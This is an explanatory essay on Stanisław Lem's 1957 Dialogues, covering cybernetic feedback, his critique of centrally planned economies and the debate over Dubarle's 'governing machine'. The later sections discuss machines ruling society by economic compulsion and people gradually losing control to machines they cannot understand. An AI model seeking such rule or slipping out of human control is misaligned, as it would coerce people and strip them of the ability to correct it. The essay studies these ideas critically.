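# Stanisław Lem's Dialogues (1957) and the Idea of Machines That Govern Society

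## The book and the cybernetics behind it

*Dialogues* (in Polish, *Dialogi*) is the first philosophical book by Stanisław Lem (1921–2006), a Polish writer known mostly for science fiction such as *Solaris*. It consists of eight conversations between two men, Hylas and Philonous, about what cybernetics might explain. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and, more disputedly, societies; the American mathematician Norbert Wiener named it in 1948. Six of the conversations deal with personal identity, consciousness and artificial brains. In the last two, Lem applies the same ideas to society and asks why rule from a single centre goes wrong and whether machines or science could do better.

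### Editions, title and form

Lem wrote the dialogues between 1954 and 1956, and Wydawnictwo Literackie in Kraków published them in 1957. A second edition followed in 1972. In its preface, dated August 1971 and included in the Slovak edition, *Dialógy*, Lem (2019) concedes that parts of the book had aged and that some of its predictions had turned out false. Updating the text would have meant rewriting it, so he left it unchanged and added four essays. One compares his forecasts with what had become of cybernetics, another discusses the pathology of social control, and the other two, on ethics and on values in biology, had already appeared in a philosophical journal. Peter Butko, who translated the book into Slovak, estimates in his foreword to *Dialógy* that the additions make up almost half of the volume. MIT Press published Butko's English translation on 28 September 2021, according to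 NetGalley (2021), a service for advance copies. Penguin Random House describes it as the first English translation and quotes the phrase "conceived under the spell of cybernetics" from Lem's preface.

The first edition had a much longer title, a mock-antique list of fifteen subjects that begins with atomic resurrection and includes the philosophical benefits of cannibalism, sadness in a test tube and the epilepsy of capitalism. The last two subjects are "governing machines" (*maszyny do rządzenia*) and "designing social systems", so readers in 1957 could see on the title page that the book discussed machines that govern. Butko advises readers to take the list only half seriously, and the second edition dropped it.

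Lem borrowed the form and both names from the philosopher George Berkeley's *Three Dialogues between Hylas and Philonous* (1713). "Hylas" comes from the Greek word for matter, and "Philonous" means a lover of mind. Berkeley's Philonous speaks for the author and argues that matter does not exist. Lem's Philonous accepts that matter exists and objects only to hasty conclusions about it. *Between an Animal and a Machine* (Majewski, 2018), a study of Lem's theoretical works, describes Hylas as a naive enthusiast and Philonous, who does most of the talking, as a thoughtful sage.

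There are reasons not to read every speech of Philonous as Lem's settled opinion. In *Tako rzecze Lem*, a book of conversations with the critic Stanisław Bereś (Lem and Bereś, 2019), Lem recalls drafting an outline for the first dialogue and then having to refute, one by one, the counterarguments of a colleague named Oświęcimski. Philonous also changes roles, from picking apart Hylas's scheme in the first dialogue to proposing schemes of his own by the seventh. And because Lem did not revise the text in 1971, Philonous still expresses a confidence in cybernetics that Lem no longer had.

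### A thermostat and its vocabulary

A room thermostat illustrates the terms used in the later argument. Someone sets it to 20 degrees. A sensor measures the air temperature, and the device compares the reading with the setting, turning the boiler on if the room is too cold and off once it is warm enough. The thermostat is the *regulator*, the part of a system that receives information and issues corrections. In a state, the regulator may be an official, a ministry or, conceivably, a machine. *Feedback* is the return of the measured result to the regulator, so that the next command depends on what the last one did. Owczarek describes it more generally as a system's output states acting on its input states. When feedback holds a quantity near its set value, the result is *homeostasis*, which the human body achieves with its own temperature. In 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built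 a machine, the Homeostat, to imitate homeostasis. Feedback can also drive the temperature further from the setting with every reading, as it would if an electrician crossed the wires so that the boiler fired when the room was hot. Engineers call this positive feedback, and the correcting kind negative feedback.

*Information* travels round the loop. In a thermostat, it is the answer to a single question, whether the room is too cold. If yes and no are equally likely, the answer carries one bit. In general, a message of probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so less likely messages carry more information. Claude Shannon developed this measure. Wiener tied it to thermodynamics, where entropy measures disorder, and treated information as entropy's opposite. Lem follows Wiener. In a passage quoted in *Cybernetyczne przygody Stanisława Lema* (Ziemian, 2025), he calls information the child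 of a thermodynamics stood on its head. Shannon complained decades later that people kept expecting the measure to capture meaning, which it does not do, and anyone who applies it to a society has to keep that limit in mind.

Late information causes trouble for a regulator. Suppose a system can both heat and cool, and each hour it changes the temperature by the difference between the target and its reading. With a fresh reading, it takes a room from 17 degrees to a target of 20 in one step. With a reading an hour old, the hourly temperatures run 17, 17, 20, 23, 23, 20, 17, 17 and repeat indefinitely, because the regulator keeps correcting for a temperature that has since changed. Only the delay differs between the two cases. This repeated swinging around the target is called *oscillation*, and a stronger correction makes the swings grow.

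Wiener met this problem during the Second World War, when he worked on anti-aircraft guns, which have to aim at where the aircraft will be rather than where it is. Engineers already knew that a feedback mechanism could "hunt", swinging harder and harder until it broke. Ziemian recounts how Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any illness looked like that. Rosenblueth pointed them to intention tremor, in which a patient's hand shakes as it reaches for something. The same fault could occur in a gun mount and a nervous system, which was a good reason to study the two together.

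Wiener was much less sure about societies. The anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead pressed him to take up social and economic questions, and he declined. His statistical methods needed long runs of data from steady conditions, which a fast-changing society does not provide. He also held that social scientists disturb what they observe, and he thought friends who hoped to repeat the successes of physics in the social sciences showed "an excessive optimism". Majewski finds that Lem adopted Wiener's optimism and left his warnings aside. This is a serious criticism of the last two dialogues, because they depend on applying cybernetics to society, which Wiener refused to do.

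### How Lem came to cybernetics

After the war Lem's family left Lwów, which had become Soviet, for Kraków, where he continued studying medicine. He had written a philosophical treatise several hundred pages long, and he brought it to Mieczysław Choynowski, a doctor of philosophy with an interest in nearly everything. Choynowski told him it was worthless and then took charge of his education. Choynowski had founded a seminar on the study of science for assistants at the Jagiellonian University, and on its behalf he begged institutions in Canada and the United States for books, which arrived by the crate. He was indignant that Lem knew no English, and Lem began learning it from Wiener's *Cybernetics*. Lem told Bereś that he worked through the book page by page with a dictionary, "like Champollion" with the hieroglyphs.

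Ziemian dates Lem's part in the seminar to 1948–1950. The seminar ended for political reasons, and Lem thought he was partly to blame. In Choynowski's journal, *Życie Nauki* ("The Life of Science"), he had reported on the dispute over Trofim Lysenko, the Soviet biologist whose rejection of genetics was then official doctrine. He gave the geneticists ample space and picked out Lysenko's oddest remarks. The ministry was furious. Early in 1950 the authorities removed Choynowski as editor and moved the journal to Warsaw, and the seminar ended too. Lem and several colleagues took some of the forbidden American books home before anyone could destroy them.

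Cybernetics itself was suspect. The *Short Dictionary of Philosophy* edited by M. Rozental and P. Judin, published in Warsaw in 1955, still classed it as "a reactionary pseudoscience" aimed against materialist dialectics. Some years earlier, the people deciding whether to publish Lem's novel *The Magellan Nebula* had accused him of smuggling cybernetics into it under the invented name "mechaneuristics". In 1954, Stanisław Bogusławski, Henryk Greniewski and Jerzy Szapiro published six dialogues on cybernetics in a philosophical quarterly. In them, a supporter of cybernetics debates a Marxist critic and by the last line calls himself an ex-follower. Majewski thinks that Lem probably read these dialogues and may have taken something from their form, though certainly nothing from their content.

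After the political thaw of 1956, the official view of cybernetics reversed. Within a few years it was among the favoured sciences of the Soviet Union, and Poland followed. Greniewski, who had published with two co-authors in 1954, published a popular introduction in 1959. Polish translations of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* and Ashby's textbook appeared in 1960 and 1961, and in 1962 the economist Oskar Lange became the first chairman of a Polish Society of Cybernetics. When *Dialogues* came out in 1957, Lem could publish a book steeped in cybernetics, but his readers could not yet find the basic works in Polish, and he explained very little himself.

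### The path of the eight dialogues

In Dialogue I, Hylas announces that people will one day be immortal. He reasons that the atoms of his body change within weeks and yet he stays Hylas, so his identity must lie in their arrangement, and a machine that rebuilt the arrangement would bring back the dead. Philonous asks him to imagine that a tyrant will execute him at seven in the morning. At six, Philonous, who owns such a machine, offers to make the copy straight away and keep it ready until the execution is over. Hylas protests that the copy, even with all his memories and wishes, would be "he" and not "I", and that Hylas himself would be just as dead. But if a copy made before the death is somebody else, it is hard to see why a copy made afterwards should be Hylas. In a late note on his website, Lem.pl, Lem says that he had not understood this result himself, and half a century later he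 attributes it to a break between ordinary logic and the quantum level.

Dialogue II extends the puzzle to the relation between consciousness and matter. In Dialogue III, Philonous turns to the embryo, which grows more ordered over time although the second law of thermodynamics seems to require the opposite. He argues that the conflict is only apparent and describes development as information processing. He also introduces a threshold of minimum complexity, above which a system can produce others as complex as itself. Dialogue IV is about how hard it would be to define consciousness, or to give a machine human senses and movement.

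Dialogue V contains the idea most relevant to machines that govern. Philonous proposes that consciousness goes with a certain type of network, but he denies that this makes a person into clockwork. Someone can take a watch apart, reassemble it, run it backwards and predict its every position, and its past doesn't affect how it works. The network he describes takes in outside information and recombines what it already holds, and its earlier decisions shape later ones. He calls the result its "character" and holds the network responsible for what it does, since nothing fully determined its decisions in advance. A brain built this way would do more than carry out instructions.

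In Dialogue VI the two men consider moving a living person's mind into an artificial network. Philonous regards this as the only immortality open to human beings. It fulfills the hope Hylas began with, though with many restrictions. Hylas worries that cleverer machines might come to dominate people, but Philonous is more afraid of people who stop thinking and merely consume. On Majewski's reading, the six dialogues together mostly show that the available concepts could not settle what consciousness is, and Lem seldom pretends that cybernetics has solved the problem.

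The book then turns to society. Dialogue VII, the longest, starts from the claim that a society resembles an electronic brain more than a living organism. It uses the concepts of feedback, delay and oscillation to analyze capitalism and the centrally planned economy. Dialogue VIII discusses how differences between individuals affect society as a whole, and ends with a declaration of faith that people will build a better world.

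### Reception

Lem was already a popular novelist in 1957. Jarzębski (1977), in *Stanislaw Lem, Rationalist and Visionary*, notes that his first two science-fiction novels went through many printings and became required reading in Polish schools. His readers did not expect a philosophical dialogue on networks and entropy. Majewski has traced three responses in the press that year: a short notice recommending the book to a select audience, a summary, and a review by Wacław Sadkowski in the party daily *Trybuna Ludu*. Sadkowski found the long speeches of Philonous "boring and pointless". Lem retorted that this was like faulting an omelette for not being a beefsteak, since he had never meant the book as literature. Majewski cautions that reviewers at the time often wrote indirectly and that nobody could openly praise such a subject, so the hostility may not have been entirely sincere. Among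 specialists, only Greniewski took notice, mentioning the book in his 1959 introduction.

The second edition received no response. A proper review appeared only in 1985, a year after the book was reprinted. In it, Marek Oramus wrote that Lem's refusal to explain himself worked as a "natural selection of readers".

Later critics focused mainly on Dialogue VII, and several have read the first six as a smokescreen to hide an attack on the political system from the censor. Lem's own account partly supports this. He told Bereś that he had put into the book the best of what he knew about how the communist system worked, and that translating it into cybernetic language had undoubtedly helped. But he also said that when he and Oświęcimski argued out the resurrection dialogue, he had no idea that a book would come of it, so he had no reason then to disguise one. The cybernetic vocabulary may well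 have protected the political argument, but Lem had taken it up for its own sake years before he applied it to the planned economy.

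## Why central control fails

In Dialogue VII, Lem has Philonous explain why a planned economy keeps swinging between shortages and emergency campaigns. Philonous argues that when every correction has to pass through a single centre, corrections come late and are too strong, and the rulers end up holding the system together by force. He blames this structure rather than stupid or wicked planners.

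### Delay and overcorrection

Philonous treats a society as a set of people joined by feedback. These connections are loose enough for a revolution to rearrange the people, which is impossible with an animal's organs. He therefore prefers to compare society to an electronic brain, though he soon admits to exaggerating the comparison. Unlike a lung, each element of a society is a person, and therefore a whole network with its own interests.

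Philonous puts the delay in feedback at about a thousandth of a second in an electronic network, a tenth of a second in a nervous system, and months or years in a society. Regular disturbances from outside can make a delayed regulator perform even worse. If gusts of wind hit an aircraft at intervals that match its autopilot's delay, each correction arrives when it is no longer needed, and the aircraft weaves along its course. Philonous says that a feedback system starts to oscillate when its delay equals half the period of the disturbance, because each correction then pushes in the wrong direction.

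A small calculation, which is an illustration and not Lem's, takes the late thermostat a step further, to swings that grow. Let *e(t)* be the error in period *t*, for example the amount by which the supply of shoes exceeds demand. The regulator overcorrects a little, by 1.2 times the error it sees. If its information is current, then

*e(t+1) = e(t) − 1.2·e(t)*

and an initial error of 1 becomes −0.2, then 0.04, then −0.008. It dies out. If the information is one period old, then

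*e(t+1) = e(t) − 1.2·e(t−1)*

and, starting from 1 and 1, the errors run −0.2, −1.4, −1.16, 0.52, 1.91, 1.29, −1.01, −2.55. The shoe surplus turns into a shortage, then into a bigger surplus and a bigger shortage.

With current information, a regulator's error dies out as long as each correction is less than twice the error it measures. If the information is one period old, the correction must be smaller than the measured error, and at two periods it must be less than about 0.62 times that error. A regulator with old information therefore has to correct more gently or get newer information. A government that answers each shortage with a larger campaign is instead correcting more strongly.

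No real economy has a fixed coefficient of 1.2, and Philonous would object to assuming one, because he holds that the laws of a society change as its members learn from experience. He calls this "nonlinearity", although mathematicians use that word for effects out of proportion to their causes.

### The market's short loops

Philonous finds oscillation in capitalism too. When a product sells at a profit, producers make more of it, and for a while their profits rise. But the extra goods keep arriving after demand has been met. Producers then cut output and dismiss workers, who buy less, so demand falls further. Philonous likens the resulting crisis to a runaway discharge in a nerve network. Hylas asks whether crises are the epilepsy of capitalism, and Philonous answers, "With a grain of salt, one could say that." Majewski points out that the phrase comes from Hylas, the naive speaker, so readers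 need not take it too seriously.

Governments can dampen these swings without removing their cause. Philonous credits the economist John Maynard Keynes with finding a cybernetic remedy before cybernetics existed, in which the state makes emergency investments when purchasing power drops. Philonous also expected automation to bring capitalism to a critical point within twenty years, because workers replaced by machines would have no wages to spend. Capitalism survived past 1977.

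The market has crises, but its feedback loops are short. A trader who stocks the wrong goods soon finds out and pays for the mistake. No office has to ensure that somebody does each necessary job, because people who need an income look for work that isn't being done. An institution that serves nobody disappears. Philonous gives the example of a bureaucratic travel agency, which goes bankrupt much as a badly adapted species dies out.

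### How decisions move upward

In what Philonous calls the centralised system, the same centre directs production and holds political power. News of a shortage has to travel from the edge of society to the centre, and the decision has to travel back. Lem regards this long loop as the most important source of delay in the socialist model.

The delay also tends to grow. Philonous says that decisions tend to move up the hierarchy, or to "flee up" in the English version that Majewski gives. One reason is that, under the plan, people's own interests no longer push them towards what society needs, so those lower down have little cause to act unprompted. The other is that a large institution makes its members less independent by turning them into links that pass information along. More and more questions reach a small group at the top, until they exceed its "information capacity". The centre takes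 on more staff to relieve the overload, but this lengthens the delay by adding layers of "switching stations" through which every message must pass.

Philonous compares a centralised state to an organism without reflexes, which would have to control its heartbeat, blood pressure, breathing and tissue chemistry consciously and could do nothing else. Hylas objects that animals are centralised too, because they have brains. Philonous concedes that he has simplified. The brain directs an animal's dealings with its surroundings, such as the search for food, while reflex centres and local connections between tissues regulate the inside of the body. Much of this local regulation continues even if a part of the body loses its link with the brain. Philonous therefore accepts having a centre, but objects to one that tries to regulate everything.

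Hylas's second objection is that capitalism also has enormous institutions, such as trusts and monopolies, and they often work well. Philonous replies that customers put constant pressure on them. In a planned economy, an institution can keep growing after it has stopped being useful, because nothing eliminates it.

Under central control, factories that depend on one another fall out of step, and because they hold few spare parts, one late delivery stops the next factory. Its workers suffer for a delay they did not cause and work less well afterwards. Output falls behind early in a production cycle, and the factories rush to catch up near the end. This last pattern is the closest Dialogue VII comes to a testable sign of oscillation in the plan, but it is weak evidence, because a deadline alone can make people rush even if every message arrives on time.

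Some of the faults Philonous describes are problems of motive rather than delay, so a faster machine in the ministry might not fix them. A socialist manager answers for fulfilling the plan, not for whether anyone wants the goods. The plan also relies on workers being motivated by the social usefulness of their labour, which is hard to feel when each person contributes so little of the total. Philonous admits that after nearly forty years of socialism, output per worker is still lower than under capitalism.

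Lem criticizes a particular way of running a socialist economy, but he does not conclude that capitalism is better. He compares the two systems to gas turbines and piston engines. Turbines are so far less efficient, he says, yet engineers expect them to prevail. He still considers social ownership of the means of production necessary for a good society, though not sufficient.

### Stability by force

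An animal population lasts only if it is in balance with its surroundings. Philonous refers to the equations of the mathematician Vito Volterra, in which predator and prey populations rise and fall together. A society can last without such balance, because its rulers can stabilise it by force.

Philonous imagines a man who starts a steam engine that has no governor, the device that automatically limits its speed. The engine runs faster and faster, and the building shakes. At first the man insists that all is well, then he braces the walls with iron rails. When he cuts the steam, the engine runs too slowly for his purposes, so he opens the valve again. Philonous sees the same pattern in the policy of a centralised state. When the authorities relax their pressure, disturbances grow, and they take fright and tighten it again. Removing coercion therefore does not cure the system unless people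 also build in the self-regulation it lacks.

Coercion also damages the information on which control depends. In another of his examples, a ship's captain makes seasickness punishable by death. A strong-willed passenger may manage not to be sick, but the ship rocks as before. In the same way, a centralised state suppresses information that contradicts the plan: news of discontent over shortages and trouble on the farms, awkward research, and for some years cybernetics itself. In the shoe example, the regulator would now receive an error of zero instead of an outdated one.

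The state then needs another explanation for whatever goes wrong. Philonous recalls a tribe from Dialogue III that lived on a plain and saw distant objects vanish below the horizon. If the tribe refused to accept that the earth is round, it would have to believe that some unclean force was stealing the objects. He says the "remnants of capitalism" in people's minds play the same role in the socialist model.

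Philonous explains in the same way why brave revolutionaries become tyrants. They build an apparatus of repression against the enemies of the new order. When production falters and persuasion fails, they need only change its aim slightly to turn it on friends. Each step follows from the one before, without any tyrannical whim. He also mentions a conjecture that large states need more force than small ones for similar structural reasons, much as elephants need thick legs, but says there are too few observations to confirm it.

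If the structure produces the terror, the people who order it seem to bear little responsibility. Yet in Dialogue V Philonous held minds responsible for their decisions, and he never reconciles the two positions. He does warn that a suffering population will look for culprits and may blame intellectuals, Jews or whoever else is at hand.

Majewski notes that Lem avoids naming specific events in his account of the socialist system. He attributes this partly to fear of the censor and partly to the difficulty of making such general statements specific. Lem does not measure delays or compare ministries. Dialogue VII offers a plausible mechanism, which readers had to check against what they knew of their own country.

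### "Applied Cybernetics": the economy behind the plan

Lem gave more details in "Applied Cybernetics: An Example from the Field of Sociology", one of the essays he added for the second edition. He complains that nobody has written a handbook on the pathology of socialist government because people assume that only an enemy of socialism would want one. He argues that, by the same logic, a textbook of clinical pathology would be an attack on healthy people.

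The essay adds that a system with a memory gets used to being corrected, as a patient gets used to sleeping pills. Lem imagines a country where two parties alternate in power and change the law on capital punishment eight times in two years. A murderer in August faces death, one in September life imprisonment, and one in October death again. Either law might be defensible, but the switching makes both seem unjust. As a government issues more and more decrees, each can therefore have less effect.

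He then describes a model that a computer could simulate. Several automata, each able to learn conditioned reflexes, are wired together, and after a while one dominates the rest. The dominant automaton is the one that has become least sensitive to incoming signals, not the one that sends signals fastest. But the less information it receives from the others, the more likely it is to send them commands they cannot carry out, which leaves it in control in name only.

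In Lem's Poland, the impossible order is a plan that exceeds what the country can physically produce. Managers first try to fulfil it legally and run into what officials call "objective difficulties". There is not enough for everyone, and in the essay's words, quoted by Majewski, "those who formally are still partners become, in fact, rivals". They compete as firms do in a market, but illegally, because the plan makes no provision for competition. Which parts of the plan are carried out depends on personal connections. For example, a manager agrees to build something for a town, though he has no duty to, because someone there knows someone who can later get him imported machinery.

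Lem calls these networks informal groups of a higher order. He distinguishes them from ordinary corruption because many of the members want no private gain, only to get a school, a factory or a bridge built. In one of his examples, a builder has to open a dyke to put up a bridge. The water authority is slow to give permission, so the builder goes ahead without it and causes a flood. Only well-placed friends can send men and equipment at once and smooth the matter over later. If the builder had followed the rules, the bridge would have been late or never finished.

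When the country cannot carry out the whole plan, capable managers choose the feasible parts. Lem rejects the comparison with leaving the choice to chance, because managers are people, not programmed automata, and never carry out a plan at random. He argues that the law could instead have granted the provinces autonomy within clear limits, which could have benefited the whole state. The provinces had drifted into a degree of independence as local party officials and managers merged into the same networks, but this independence depended on personal acquaintances, and a change of personnel could end it.

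The groups help, but they also do damage. Their members get used to breaking the law and teach others to do the same. They look after their own projects at the expense of the national economy and care only about the costs they cannot hide from the centre. Official statistics do not show the waste, because it turns up somewhere else. A tyre factory can report that it has met its target even though its bad tyres wear out the suspension of cars and the car maker has to pay for the repairs.

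In this way the centre loses sight of what is really happening and keeps trying to reform a structure that now exists only on paper. Exposing the groups would not help much, since enforcing every rule at once would halt production. Lem compares this to curing a limp by tearing off the leg. So the government pretends to be in control and punishes only some offenders. The groups keep up the same pretence because their influence depends on secrecy, and they have reason to resist any reform that would make that influence unnecessary.

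To repair the system, Lem argues, the government should first map how the economy really works. It should then make sure people have the powers their tasks require, and build up reserves so that managers can get materials legally instead of relying on friends. Appeals to conscience should come last, because people have stopped listening after years of slogans.

The essay is more persuasive than the account of oscillation in Dialogue VII because it shows what a manager gains and risks at each step. It still contains no survey and leaves its factories and towns unnamed. Majewski admires its insight but finds its cybernetic terms far from their technical meaning and closer to imagery. In the early 1980s Lem wrote that his diagnosis had "turned out to be terribly true". He was judging his own work, though the Polish economy was by then in open crisis.

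### Was the rest of the book a smokescreen?

The force of this criticism helps explain why some critics read the first six dialogues as a smokescreen. Owczarek (2018), in *Rozważania o filozofii umysłu na podstawie Dialogów Stanisława Lema*, an article on the book's philosophy of mind, attributes a version of this view to the critic Jerzy Jarzębski. She replies that the questions of identity and consciousness would be just as important even if they served as camouflage. In her view, Lem had a political aim but also wanted to find out whether, and under what conditions, human consciousness could move into an artificial brain. This is a good defence of the six dialogues, but it does not settle why Lem included them.

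Majewski calls the political reading of *Dialogues* acceptable but limited. He finds it hard to believe that anyone would write a whole book just to conceal one attack in it. He adds that this reading would turn the book into a pamphlet, which would become dated, as pamphlets do.

The text gives him some support. Dialogue VII builds on the earlier dialogues. Its comparison of a slump with a seizure depends on their discussion of nerve networks, and the tribe on the plain comes from Dialogue III. At the end of Dialogue VI, Philonous announces that sociology is the next subject and perhaps the hardest, which would be an odd choice if Lem hoped to bore the censor into missing it. Dialogue VII also openly discusses the socialist model, secret decrees and the repression of loyal supporters. Fear of the censor may well explain why Lem named no ministers or events, but it is a poor explanation for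 his writing six dialogues about the mind.

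## Whether a machine could govern

If a planned economy swings because its centre is slow and overloaded, a faster centre might steady it. A computer could collect reports from every factory and shop, work out the corrections and send them back before the situation changed. People had been discussing such machines for several years when Lem began *Dialogues*.

### Dubarle's machine and Wiener's answer

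Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar who wrote on the philosophy of science, reviewed Wiener's *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948. He wondered whether a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine, might one day make up for the failings of ordinary politics. Dubarle expected it to work with probabilities, without having to predict exactly what each person would do. It would treat political life as a game in the sense of John von Neumann, the mathematician whose game theory studies choices that depend on what other people choose. A state with such a machine would be the best-informed player, and could offer everyone else a choice between immediate ruin and planned cooperation without using open violence.

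Suppose a baker earns 10 by charging what he likes and 4 by following the state's plan. The machine calculates how much cheap bread the state must sell nearby to reduce the 10 to zero. The baker may still refuse to follow the plan, but he would then earn nothing instead of 4.

Dubarle did not expect the machine soon. It would need an enormous amount of data, and its predictions would become unstable once masses of people began reacting to them. He thought the game could stay stable only if most players remained ignorant or willingly handed their decisions to a privileged few. He feared a world state that would make Hobbes's Leviathan look like a joke and would deliberately commit injustice to achieve "the statistical happiness of the masses".

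Wiener quoted the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), which Majewski describes as a collection of essays for the general public. Wiener thought the machine far too crude to seize power by itself. He feared people who might use it to increase their control over everyone else, and politicians who might govern as narrowly as a machine would, whether or not they used one. He also warned that anyone who leaves a decision to a machine remains responsible for that decision.

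### Hylas's fear in Dialogue VI

Hylas raises the question of domination before he and Philonous begin to discuss society. In Dialogue VI (Lem, 1957, in the Japanese translation, *対話*), Philonous praises "artificial geniuses" and asks why people who stay calm beside a crane ten thousand times stronger than they are should take offence at a machine a thousand times more intelligent. Hylas replies that his dignity is not the issue. A crane needs an operator, he says, but a thinking machine might manage without people altogether.

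Philonous ridicules the popular picture of a future factory, in which a man in a white coat watches a control panel in a bright hall with palm trees. In a new kind of chemical plant, useful substances may exist for only a fraction of a second in a stream of burning gas, and human nerves are too slow to control the reaction. The man has nothing to do while the plant runs well, and if the controlling machine breaks down, other machines can repair it faster than he can. Hylas asks who will repair the repair machines. Philonous answers that no endless series is needed, because a group of machines can control one another in a closed circle. For now, people step in when the whole circle fails, but he does not promise that they always will.

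Hylas then describes how people might gradually lose control. At first the machines do work that people can roughly follow. Later they produce theories that nobody can understand or apply, and people depend on the machines for more and more of life. In the end people become brainless servants of steel geniuses and perhaps worship them as gods.

Philonous replies that this has already happened, and without computers. He says the division of labour and the means of production created the state, a machine that ran on regardless of anyone's will and weighed heavily on individuals. In some periods people revered it almost as a god. He concludes that people must never give up control over anything they make, or trust any invention or social arrangement to bring a golden age by itself. Since electronic brains will certainly improve, and nobody will be able to banish them afterwards, he thinks people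 should think through even the worst consequences in advance. Otherwise the results could be worse than the crises and unemployment of the free market.

Philonous calls for vigilance but does not explain how people could control a machine whose reasoning they cannot follow, which was Hylas's main worry. His comparison with the state is more useful than his advice. It implies that people can lose control to something with no mind or ambition, simply because nobody is in a position to stop it.

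### The passage in Dialogue VII

The title of the first edition mentions governing machines, but Dialogue VII discusses them only briefly, in one question from Hylas and a two-paragraph reply. In the Japanese translation, this takes up roughly half a page of a thirty-five-page dialogue. Hylas says he has read somewhere about an electronic network that would steer all social processes as the supreme authority, and asks what Philonous thinks of it. He expresses no hope for such a machine and does not defend it afterwards.

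Philonous attributes the idea of a governing machine to some cyberneticists and calls it purely theoretical. He says that people under capitalism compete more than they cooperate, so their dealings resemble the games that von Neumann studied, in which the winners get wealth and success and the losers get poverty. He admits that this simplifies matters enormously. The machine would be one of the players and would know every move and every condition of the game, so it could work out the most probable next state of society and make moves that the other players would have to go along with or lose.

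Lem names neither Dubarle nor Wiener here, but the resemblance to Dubarle's review is too close to be an accident. Both men start from von Neumann's game theory, make the machine the best-informed player and have it rule by threatening the other players with ruin. Philonous also mentions a statistical happiness that the machine would achieve at the expense of individuality. Lem could have found all of this in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, since he had learned to read Wiener in English, but the passage does not show whether he did.

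In his second paragraph, Philonous objects that the machine would work by economic compulsion, just as capitalism does, and adds that this is no coincidence. He says some people therefore hope that it will save capitalism when the economists cannot, while others regard it as a kind of electronic Antichrist that would make all social life uniform. He grants that someone may build such a machine one day, but says that someone could also build a machine for psychological torture, and he cannot see why anyone would want either. He says people need a better social system, not an electronic ruler, and Hylas then changes the subject.

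Philonous rejects machine rule as undesirable and proposes no limits that would make it acceptable. He does not argue that the machine would lack information, make mistakes or turn against its builders. He also considers it only in a capitalist economy, where independent players compete. It is strange that he leaves out the planned economy after discussing it for so many pages, because the planning office is the obvious place for a governing machine. There it would issue orders instead of outplaying competitors, and the objection to economic compulsion would not apply in the same form.

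The choice between an electronic ruler and a better system is also less clear than Philonous suggests, because a better system still needs regulators, and some of them might be machines. He himself argues for much of the dialogue that a society should regulate many of its affairs automatically. His case against central control would justify rejecting a single machine with supreme authority, but rejecting every machine that makes public decisions would require a further argument, which Dialogue VII does not contain.

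### Computers as models of society

Philonous is more open to using computers only to test a plan. Hylas asks whether governments should stop experimenting on whole nations until they can try out their designs on an electronic model. He compares acting sooner to setting off across the Atlantic in one of the first aeroplanes.

Philonous says engineers could not build a complete model of society in a thousand years, because it would need the equivalent of a brain for every member. They would have to work with a few summary quantities, as astronomers do when they calculate a planet's path from its mass, position and velocity and ignore its individual atoms.

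The difficulty is choosing the right quantities to model a society. A human trait may have no visible effect under the present system, so the designers leave it out. Under the new system the trait may become important, and the society that looked ideal in the computer turns out badly. Lem concludes that a model could show with fair certainty that a design is faulty, but could never guarantee that a design will work. Philonous expects even a simplified model to take at least a century, and thinks humanity cannot wait that long.

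This gives the computer a limited but useful role, in which it could veto a bad plan, or at least warn against it, while people decided what to try. The same point supports an argument, which Philonous does not use, against letting a machine govern. A governing machine has to predict how people will respond to its own policies, including ones no society has tried. For untried policies, its predictions would depend on the same risky choice of quantities, and no one would be left to doubt the result.

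### What a faster regulator would repair

Fast computation would help most with delay. A computer that supplied current information would stop the growing swings in the shoe economy described earlier, even if the corrections stayed the same size. It could also relieve the overloaded officials at the top and remove some of the offices that every message has to pass through. Some delay would remain, because goods would still take time to make and transport.

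False reports are a harder problem. Philonous says that under central control people learn to pretend, until they no longer report that there is no bread and say instead that they are not hungry. A small calculation, again not Lem's, shows what this does to a perfectly fast regulator. Let *s(t)* be the true shortage of shoes in thousands of pairs, and suppose that managers, afraid of blame, always conceal 10 of it. The machine receives their reports at once and corrects by 1.2 times the shortage it sees:

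*s(t+1) = s(t) − 1.2·(s(t) − 10)*

Starting from 30, the true shortage runs 6, 10.8, 9.84, 10.03 and settles at 10. The swings die out, as the engineers promised, but the economy remains permanently short of shoes by exactly the amount that the managers hide, and the machine's records show no shortage. More computing power would not help. The planners would need independent measurements, or managers who could safely report bad news.

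Speed also does not correct a badly chosen goal. If the plan sets a target for the number of tyres but not for how long they last, a faster regulator will only produce the quota of bad tyres sooner. Somebody outside the loop has to notice that the quota was the wrong goal.

People learn from experience, as Philonous stressed, and they would learn from dealing with a machine too. Once managers worked out how it responded to their reports, they would adjust the reports, and past data would become a poor guide to how people would behave. Dubarle had seen this when he wrote that the game would be stable only if most players were ignorant or obedient. Lem adopted Dubarle's picture of the all-knowing player but left out this obstacle, although it would have fitted his own account of society very well.

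A governing machine would therefore remove only some of the faults of central control, and it might make the rest harder to see. People have less reason to demand local decisions when a ministry's computer produces quick, definite answers than when the ministry is visibly overwhelmed.

### The right to rule

Even if engineers solved all these problems and the machine governed well, it might still have no right to govern. This right, called *legitimacy*, is distinct from competence and depends on who sets the goals, who consents and who can correct or remove the ruler.

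Lem gives his view of goals in another part of Dialogue VII, where Philonous says that cybernetics, like every other science, does not address human happiness. People must choose their norms, because nobody can prove them. Only then can they ask scientists whether a society that satisfies those norms is possible and whether it would last. Lem does not apply this view to a governing machine, but it implies that no amount of calculation would entitle the machine to set its own goal. The machine might find that people's aims conflict, but it would still be up to people to decide which to sacrifice.

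Philonous comes closer to the question of consent when he complains that nobody asks people under capitalism whether they accept the rules of the economic game or are able to play it. Those who do not know the rules, or will not follow them, are ruined. He says that the machine would govern by the same compulsion, so the complaint applies to it as well, and the baker who picks 4 over nothing has hardly consented to be governed.

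Philonous never considers whether people could freely vote to install such a machine, but a remark in Dialogue VIII suggests how he might answer. When Hylas points out that a mediocre king can decide between war and peace merely because of his position, Philonous replies that people in an ideal society would not be free to put its fate in one person's hands. He is talking about human rulers, but if the same holds for machines, even a unanimous vote would not make a machine's rule legitimate.

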